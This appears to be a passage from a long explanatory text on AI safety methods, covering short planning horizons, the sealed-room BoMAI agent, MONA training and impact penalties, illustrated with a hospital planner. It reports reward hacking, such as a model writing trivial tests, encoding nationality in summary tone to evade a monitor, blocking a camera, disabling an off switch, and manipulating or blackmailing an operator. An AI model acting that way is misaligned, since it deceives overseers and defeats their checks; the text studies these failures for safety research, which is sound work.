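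The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. If the planner considers only immediate rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can be best, so errors in predicting what happens next cannot change its choice. With ten states, two actions and a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best, and the planner may pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

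Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with γ_eval at 0.99. An intermediate planning horizon did best, and the best horizon grew as the planner got more data. The same pattern appeared in a search program that could sample only part of an accurate model. Its best search depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Recent systems show a similar effect. On four control tasks in *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the system's usual six. Such planners observe the real world and plan again after every step, so a short horizon can be enough.

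A model's accuracy over one step doesn't show how far ahead it can plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task, and the version with the best one-step accuracy was the worst planner. Three versions are too few to explain why. Still, a hospital that picks a model for its accurate forecasts of the next month shouldn't assume that the model can plan a year ahead.

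None of this makes a short horizon safe. Jiang and colleagues judge every policy by its true rewards over the full evaluation horizon, so in their work a shorter planning horizon helps only by avoiding errors. But the hospital judges plans by the names on a list, and a more accurate model would make its planner better at finding the plan that defers care. The benefit of a shorter horizon also disappears as the model becomes more accurate, which is when a planner is most able to carry out a long scheme.

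### An agent that cares only about the current episode

The most detailed attempt to get safety from a short horizon is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends with zero reward for any remaining steps, and the door opens only after that. There is also a time limit.

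BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Power in the outside world is therefore useless to it, however intelligent it is. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later extension, presents this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

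The agent also has to believe that outside power is useless. It might instead suppose that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that believed it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell.

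Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favoring models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They multiply each model's initial weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs and β is between 0 and 1. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true model, because it must track those events as well as the room. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Their evidence for the assumption is slight. Among better-than-median agents on a public leaderboard, agents for larger simulated environments used more memory.

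The proof also assumes that the room is sealed, that the computer hasn't been tampered with, and that one of the world models BoMAI considers is true. The last assumption makes the algorithm impractically slow, since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Even then, the guarantee holds only "in the limit", meaning that the agent becomes unambitious after some number of episodes that the proof doesn't specify. The argument that it is safe before then is informal.

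### Objections to the sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen offered prizes for criticism of a draft. He suggested sealing the room that held the computer by using a glass box inside two concrete ones, with vacuums between them and explosives to destroy everything if air leaked in. The operator would type by blocking laser beams. One commenter still would not trust this design with a superintelligent AI, because there might be unknown ways out, and the computer's power supply and the room's cooling also had to fit inside.

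Wei Dai was more worried about the operator. The agent has every reason to manipulate the person who gives the rewards, and that person eventually leaves. Dai imagined the operator adopting a very persuasive worldview and spreading it, even though the agent had no interest in that outcome. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely if nothing was selecting for one, and suggested adding a second person to watch for signs of manipulation and end the episode if they saw any. Dai replied that repeatedly blocking one form of manipulation and trying again would increase the chance of meeting a catastrophic one. The dispute depends on how dangerous accidental side effects can be, which the proof doesn't address.

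Cohen and colleagues also considered blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They argue that the threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who does nothing also can't use the answer.

Other objections concern usefulness. Dai pointed out that if an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator would leave the room after a yes and the rewards would end. Giving one reward for the whole episode would partly fix this. Paul Christiano objected that the agent learns to give answers that look good to a person, which may not be good answers. This problem is harder to fix. Another commenter concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen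 agreed, but expected manipulation to be quite hard.

A commenter gave the example of advice to build wind farms, which might look excellent in the room but later kill birds and let pests spread. The hospital would have this problem with any plan, because a manager in the room has to reward the plan before anyone carries it out. The agent is in effect rewarded for a convincing document, and its score leaves out the plan's results in the first twelve months as well as in month thirteen.

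### Tasks that fit within the limits

Some researchers would use a system's planning horizon to decide whether to ban it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because testing is unlikely to reveal whether such an agent would deceive people. Osogami notes that the only specific measure they suggest for "sufficiently capable" is training compute, which is a weak indicator of how far ahead a system plans.

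A short scoring horizon suits tasks whose benefits and harms both appear before it ends. For example, a program can check a proof while the operator waits. Cohen suggested having BoMAI propose a protein, which automatic equipment would then make and test. At the hospital, next week's operating theatre schedule is a good candidate, because by Friday the managers will know whether each operation had the staff it needed. They can also fix the size of a step, which makes a limit on the plan's length meaningful.

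Longer tasks can still be done if they divide into parts that are worth doing on their own. The hospital could approve 25 Saturday sessions at a time, because a month of extra operations helps 100 patients even if the managers then stop. Research is harder to divide. Cohen imagined a cancer researcher taking a proposal out of the room, testing it, and returning better able to judge the next one. That might work over many rounds, but BoMAI's reward would not depend on whether the treatment cured anyone.

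Training nurses, replacing old equipment and building a new wing don't divide this way. They take up money and staff long before they help patients, so a twelve-month score includes their costs but not their benefits. To get more staff into operating theatres by December, a planner could start by cancelling the nurses' training.

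## Rewarding each step by forecast instead of outcome

The managers could protect the nurses' training by adding its expected future benefit to the score for the month in which it takes place. Suppose a month of training means eight fewer operations that month, and the managers forecast that it will allow 60 extra operations in later years. A planner scored on that month alone would cancel the training, which scores −8. If the managers add their forecast to the month's score, the training scores 52 and the planner keeps it, even though the planner still plans only one month ahead.

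In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea and called it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Myopic optimization means training each step only on its own immediate reward. Non-myopic approval is an overseer's forecast of a step's long-term value, which the agent receives as reward before anyone sees the outcome. They wanted MONA to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it, even when the overseer can't detect the hacking.

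The underlying idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent would do whatever its overseer would rate most highly, instead of whatever leads to some outcome. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, credits Christiano and says the new work was meant to state the idea more rigorously, distinguish it from similar methods and test it.

### What each step earns

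Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and strengthening those that lead to reward. In state *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action *a* that maximizes

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + ⋯ ],

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs to the end of the episode. The terms in brackets give an early action credit for the later rewards it makes possible. Myopic optimization drops them and maximizes *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) alone. MONA puts the overseer's forecast in their place:

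*r*^I(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*^A(*s*ᵢ, *a*).

Here *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is the approval.

Suppose the hospital's planner makes two decisions. In January it chooses how to count the waiting list, and in February it chooses how to shorten it. In January it could propose counting only patients whose phone numbers the staff have confirmed within the past month. In February it could tell the staff to stop confirming phone numbers. Both sound like minor administration, but together they would empty the list without treating anyone. With invented scores and no discounting, the January decision looks like this:

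| January's choice | Managers' rating in January | Best score available in February | Total under ordinary training | January's score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who needs surgery | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Count only patients with confirmed numbers | 5 | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Ordinary training favors the phone-number rule, while MONA favors the honest count. The managers don't have to work out the rule's purpose, as long as they rate the rule slightly lower than the honest count. If they rated both choices 6, MONA would favor neither, and the planner's choice would depend on its existing tendencies.

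Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward by itself. For example, the planner could count everyone in January and still propose the ten-day letter in February. The method rests on the assumptions that people can judge one action more easily than a long sequence and that one action usually does less damage.

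### Why the agent has no reason to prepare a later hack

The formal argument uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could earn more by controlling it. This is the case exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary training there is such a path through every later state:

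action → immediate result → later states → later rewards.

MONA trains each action only on the immediate reward and the approval, both of which depend on the immediate result. Later states and rewards still exist, but they don't affect what the action is trained on. Farquhar and colleagues used this to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

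The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a proposal look better than it is. The theorem concerns which behavior training rewards. Like the arguments for counterfactual oracles, it doesn't establish what a trained system will pursue.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings where hacking would be easy to see. Two of the settings had two steps and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these, both methods gave the model identical feedback after each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first.

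In the coding experiment, Gemini read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer.

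After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. For a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training it switched to programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

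The easy tests were correct and so should have earned a good rating, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided them. Daniel Filan asked about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers. Lindner thought the rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He thought this preference made the experiment more realistic, because a person who couldn't fully judge the tests would still find ten identical ones strange. That seems fair, but MONA's success here then probably depended on a mild preference like the managers' 6 against 5.

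The loan experiment concerned hidden reasoning. The model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. Welsh applicants should always get the loan and English ones never should. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

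0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

A monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality or hinted at it. The ordinary agent scored close to 1 anyway, with monitor penalties below 0.002. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, the summary for a Welsh teacher who earned barely more than she spent noted a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

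The monitor mattered less than expected. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Gemini already avoided mentioning nationality before this training. Hidden reasoning can therefore develop even when open reasoning isn't penalized.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, which subtract at most 0.5 points in total, so pushing in the second box always raises the score. The researchers based approval on the value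 of each position to an agent that pushes in only one box. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA learned the intended behavior.

To check whether the agent trained with MONA avoided the trick only because it never tried it, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit. This is good evidence that the incentives matter, although the test was very simple, using a grid with only two boxes.

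Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning for a penny. The agents tried ways of signalling to each other, but settled on honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA. Because ordinary training produced no stable collusion, the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

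### Looking more than one step ahead

A designer can choose something between MONA and ordinary training by letting the agent count real rewards over *M* steps, with approval covering whatever comes after:

*r*^Iᵢ + γ*r*^Iᵢ₊₁ + ⋯ + γ^(*M*−1)*r*^Iᵢ₊_M₋₁ + *r*^A.

If *M* is 1, this is MONA, and if *M* covers the whole episode, it is essentially ordinary training. In Camera Dropbox, hacking became more common as *M* increased, but a longer horizon compensated for poor forecasts. When the researchers added large random errors to the approval, the agent often failed at the task when *M* was 1, but performed well without hacking at some intermediate values of *M*.

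The safe range depended on how complicated the hack was. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without cheating. The hospital can't turn this into a usable rule, because nobody knows how many steps the planner's easiest hack would take.

Nor does performance always improve with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The agent chooses between two paths at the start and then has no further choices. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower, would produce these totals:

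| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Path chosen | Total reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent gets lucky. An agent can get lucky with a long hack in the same way, if the hack's opening moves happen to score well within the agent's horizon, so Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. They argue that stumbling into one is much less likely, and less dangerous, than searching for one.

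### Six sources of approval

Approval must depend only on what the overseer expects an action to lead to, not on what happens afterward. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this rule in the loan experiment. They had an unchanging copy of Gemini read each summary and decide on the loan, then used that decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the tone also influenced the copy's decision. MONA had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later step, but the copy could now carry out that step in the agent's place.

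There are many ways to produce approval between a pure forecast and a measured outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them, roughly from safest to no safer than ordinary training:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge it |
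| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | It may foresee a high score without mentioning that the score comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the approval | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result becomes the approval | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
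| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer works backwards from the final reward | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the overseer's prediction of a step's usefulness to be the right reward in many cases, since people can often recognize a good step they wouldn't have thought of.

Better forecasting can make an overseer less safe if they foresee a hack's payoff but not its method. In the interview, Filan and Lindner agreed that an overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff won't reward the hack's first step, and that one who foresees both the payoff and the method will reject it. Filan's example of this problem was an AI that sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal. The overseer can correctly predict that the goal will be met without knowing how. If the hospital's planner proposed paying a contractor for every name removed from the list, the managers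 could easily predict a shorter list and approve, without anticipating that the contractor would send the ten-day letter.

Lindner found it hard to think of realistic cases like this that don't involve prediction markets or programs the AI creates. But outsourcing is an ordinary management decision, so the hospital would have to treat it as a special case. For instance, it could approve a contractor only if managers have seen the contractor's own plan.

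Giving each step its own score has become popular for reasons unrelated to safety. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, a single reward at the end provides less information about each step as tasks get longer. *TRCA* (2026) describes automatic ways to produce step scores, such as running the agent repeatedly from the same point or judging each step after the task ends. These methods save a lot of human work, but they use outcomes, so they would appear near the bottom of the table.

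*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which step rewards leave the best behavior unchanged. Roughly, the rewards must not reverse the final outcome's ranking of the available actions. A developer who trusts the outcome score would consider any reversal a mistake, but MONA depends on reversals. It helps in the January example because the outcome score ranks the phone-number rule first and the managers' approval ranks it last.

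### Learned approval in the 2026 follow-up

An overseer can't personally rate every step of a long training run, so in practice a model would have to learn to imitate the ratings. Heath tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). One model estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behavior, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

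| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the original findings but don't repeat the experiment. Only the last row comes from a new training run.

The zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The agent usually failed to push one box into a hole, so it was unlikely to manage the more complicated trick with the camera. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. The best run used 1,536 steps. With more training, the agent might learn the task, or it might find errors in the learned approval and start hacking.

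Heath points this out, and asks whether MONA was constraining the agent or the approval was too weak to teach it anything. Nobody has yet run the longer experiment that could answer this. The answer would matter a lot for the hospital, because a model that imitates the managers' ratings is another proxy score.

### Good strategies that nobody foresees

MONA treats harmful and excellent strategies alike when the overseer doesn't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained on human forecasts would probably never have learned to play it. In Go, this would only be a loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the score may be wrong, giving up strategies that nobody understands also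 prevents some disasters.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated how much performance MONA gives up. Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously when they saw it. Some of AI's new opening moves were harder to appreciate, but people could often see their point about ten moves later, in a game of around 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur to see how much better than the amateur it could become. This would be useful because Go offers an objective measure of that loss in performance.

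In theory, the agent should improve somewhat on its teacher. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over after the agent's step. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent that perfectly optimizes this approval earns at least as much as the expert, because at each decision it can pick the best available step by the expert's standards, including steps the expert wouldn't have thought of. Lindner compared this to supervising research, where recognizing a good proposal is much easier than writing one.

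If the forecasts of future reward are perfect, MONA finds the policy that is best according to the score. Perfect forecasts of the number of names on the hospital's list would include the benefits of the phone-number trick, so MONA would learn it. MONA's safety comes from the overseer forecasting only the benefits of routes they understand and accept, which can also lower the score it achieves.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and fix those systems' hacks. They recommended improving monitoring first, but warned against using the monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to evade detection.

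### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training need not produce myopic systems. If approval reflects an action's long-term value, the agent has to work out which actions have that value to earn approval. Training could therefore strengthen the same long-term planning as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ngo supported this with a piece of algebra. Any approval function *A* can be converted into a reward *R* that gives the same best policy under ordinary training:

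*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *A*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *A*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. So a one-step format does not guarantee safety by itself. However, *R* is a strange reward. It charges the agent for reaching a state where highly approved actions are available, which cancels the benefit of steering towards such states. A hospital that rewarded its planner for a short list would not arrive at it by accident.

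Ngo's main example, which Filan put to Lindner, is an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the AI plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI, the overseer might imagine the propaganda, be persuaded by it and approve the paragraph. Ngo thought this was hard to avoid, because forecasts too vague to contain the manipulation would probably also be too vague to train a very capable agent.

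Lindner conceded that a manipulative strategy could be optimal under MONA, but considered it unlikely that training would find it. The agent doesn't start out manipulating anyone, and training would reinforce a small step toward manipulation only if that step immediately raised the overseer's approval. Filan described a case where it might. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees approving of it later, so approves now, and the AI learns to make the next one a little stronger. Lindner could not rule this out, but said such coincidences should be rare.

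Farquhar and colleagues also concede that MONA offers "no guarantees", and credit Ngo for much of the concern. Each step towards a disastrous hack might look best to people. Or an agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits it to pursuing them in later steps. MONA doesn't reward this, but training might still select agents inclined to do it. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because their tasks were short and none gave the agent goals of its own.

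The objection weakens the claim that MONA produces short-sighted systems more than it weakens the claim that MONA removes one reason to hack. In the coding experiment, ordinary training clearly rewarded the agent for writing useless tests and MONA did not, whatever either agent was thinking.

### Training the hospital's planner on approval

A planner that hands over a complete twelve-month plan takes only one step, so MONA would have no later steps to ignore, and the managers would only be rating the document. To benefit from MONA, the managers would have to let the planner propose one month's changes at a time, and those changes would have to be limited enough for them to judge.

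Monthly approval could discourage deferring follow-up care and maintenance. In the earlier example, deferral at first removes 30 more names a month than Saturday sessions do, but later adds names. If the managers subtract their forecast of those extra names from deferral's score, Saturday sessions score better as long as the forecast is above 30 for each month of deferral. The actual figure was 110, so the forecast could be far too low and still lead to the right choice. But the forecast would leave out any harm the managers didn't anticipate, such as wear on the equipment.

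The managers would have to write down their ratings before acting on a proposal and not change them afterwards, whereas managers normally judge a decision by its results. They could still use the results to improve their forecasts of similar decisions, but the more closely approval tracks the list, the more MONA resembles ordinary training. And if they trained several planners and kept the one that produced the shortest list, they would again be selecting for long-term hacks, like the investment firm with its trading programs.

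Rating proposals would also take a lot of time. If training required 10,000 ratings and each took five minutes, the managers would spend about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person. A learned model could do most of the rating, but Heath's results don't yet show that such a model can teach even a simple task.

Heath suggests testing the method in healthcare and gives the example of a system that learns to order unnecessary tests. A doctor could defend each order, but the orders together would improve the system's measured performance while leaving patients worse off. Approval from clinicians might prevent this, but their judgment would be hard to model reliably for so many different patients.

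## Penalizing a plan for its side effects

When managers forecast a plan's long-term effects, they can only subtract the harms they think of. An impact penalty is a deduction for how much a plan changes the world compared with a baseline, so it can also count harms that nobody listed. The planner ranks plans by

task score − λ × impact.

The weight λ determines how much impact lowers a plan's score. If λ is zero, only the task score matters, and if it is very large, the best plan is to do nothing.

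*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why penalizing side effects can work better than banning them. A robot crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a few extra seconds to walk around it, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the robot from making the omelette. With a penalty, the robot walks around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few seconds saved, and it still makes the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

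Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, add that the task score needs an upper limit and the penalty should have none. Otherwise, an enormous score could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. The hospital's score has a natural limit because the waiting list can't fall below zero.

Besides the weight, the designer has to choose the baseline and a way to measure the difference from it.

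### What to compare a plan with

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the system started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a certain square. Two of the three penalties that used this baseline led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because nobody can undo the change once the customer has eaten it. A planner for a hospital would similarly have a reason to stop nurses from retiring.

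A better baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke, and under many of the penalties it then put the vase back, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. A hospital planner could offset by running extra sessions until the managers count the names on the list, then cancelling ordinary sessions until the list is as long as it would have been if the planner had done nothing.

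To remove this incentive, designers can compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. The agent then receives a single penalty for saving the vase, and putting it back does not cancel that penalty.

The comparison also has to include later steps. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an agent that will shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch. If the comparison covers a single step, disabling the switch now seems to change little, because an agent that waits could still disable it at the next step. With the discount factor from the paper's experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. The paper proposes predicting what would follow each choice if the agent did nothing more. At the hospital, such a prediction could include the breakdowns that follow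 cancelled maintenance.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no impact compared with a baseline of doing nothing. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a baseline like that is hard to define for every task. For the hospital, the baseline should be its ordinary timetable, not an idle hospital.

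*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines harm by comparison with inaction. It calls an AI's performance detrimental if people end up worse off, by their own preferences, than if nobody had deployed it. The further the outcome falls toward that of a world unrelated to what people want, in which the benefits of past human work are gone, the more catastrophic the performance. A broken vase would rank very low on this scale. The definition is meant for theorists, and a planner could not compute it as a penalty because it depends on people's true preferences.

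### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. To give that possibility a definite meaning, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. The impact is

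*R* = max |P(*V* | on) − P(*V* | off)|,

where *V* is a combination of values for all the variables and the maximum is over every combination. The idea is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only estimates how they would differ.

Because the measure compares probabilities, accidents that nobody could predict don't count. If an AI serves an undecided voter apricots for breakfast, and they change the voter's mood in a way that decides a very close election, the AI has changed history but has a low impact by this measure.

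Taken literally, the formula can miss a large side effect. If 100 variables are each as random as a coin toss, every combination has a probability of 2^−100. An AI that fixed 50 of the variables would raise the probability of some combinations to only 2^−50, so the largest difference would be less than a trillionth of a percent. Adding up the differences over all combinations would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

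A more serious problem for oracles and planners is that the output is itself an impact. Any coherent answer is evidence that the AI is on, and people may discuss it, copy it or change policy because of it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the content of the answer from the penalty. The AI then has to keep its other effects small, but the answer can be as dangerous as before. A planner affects the world only through its plans, so this exemption would remove almost everything worth penalizing. A planner's penalty therefore has to cover the predicted effects of carrying out the plan.

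They also describe a narrower exemption, for one desired result. For example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a year later the AI's owners announce whether that stock did best. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's pick did best with one in which a random pick happened to do best. The AI is therefore not penalized for making a lucky outcome more likely, but it is penalized for changing anything else. Similarly, a hospital could compare a plan that cuts the list to 2,800 with a year in which ordinary management happened to reach 2,800. The plan would then be penalized only for the side effects of its method.

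Two low-impact AIs could produce a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine one AI that calculates the horizontal aim of a laser for deflecting an asteroid and another that calculates the vertical aim. Each assumes that the other is off and that the laser will miss, so neither expects its answer to matter. People then combine the answers and hit the asteroid. The combined effect is useful here, but a dangerous message could be split between two oracles in a similar way.

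### Counting the options that remain

A simpler measure of difference is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Its drawback is that every irreversible change scores the maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many other situations the agent has put out of reach:

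*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0).

Here *b* is the baseline situation, *c* is the current one, and the sum is over all |*S*| possible situations *s*. *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same, falls as the route from *x* to *y* gets longer, and is 0 if there is no route.

Suppose a hospital with two working scanners could reach any of ten situations, ignoring how long each would take. If breaking one scanner puts four of those situations out of reach, the impact is 0.4. If breaking the other puts three more out of reach, the impact rises to 0.7, so the planner still has a reason to protect the second scanner after the first is broken.

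The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each situation is from every other. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the hospital can describe about a billion situations, which makes about 10^18 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this works only in very small worlds, and suggest using a set of representative situations instead. They also point out that people value some situations far more than others, while an equal average gives them all the same weight.

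### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced situations with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could achieve after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. AUP then scores an action by

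*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is the task reward. Dividing by the baseline total makes the penalty a proportion, so it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Plan A scores 10 on the task and changes the values to 9 and 2. Plan B scores 7 and changes them to 5 and 6.

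| Plan | Task score | Auxiliary values | Total change | Impact | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 9, 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.9 | 10 − 0.9λ |
| B | 7 | 5, 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.1 | 7 − 0.1λ |

Plan B beats plan A once 0.8λ is more than 3, which means a weight above 3.75. Above 70, doing nothing beats both.

More than half of plan A's impact comes from an improvement, which is an odd thing to penalize. If only losses counted, plan A's impact would be 0.4 and plan B would need a weight above 7.5 to win. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that avoids shutdown can do better at nearly every goal than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages changes that people want.

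The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and argued that different goals often depend on the same things. For example, a factory can use one machine to make many kinds of product, so breaking it would make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the AI's designers forgot to specify.

### Early tests in small worlds

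Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid. In this comparison, AUP had an accurate model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead.

| Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
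| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

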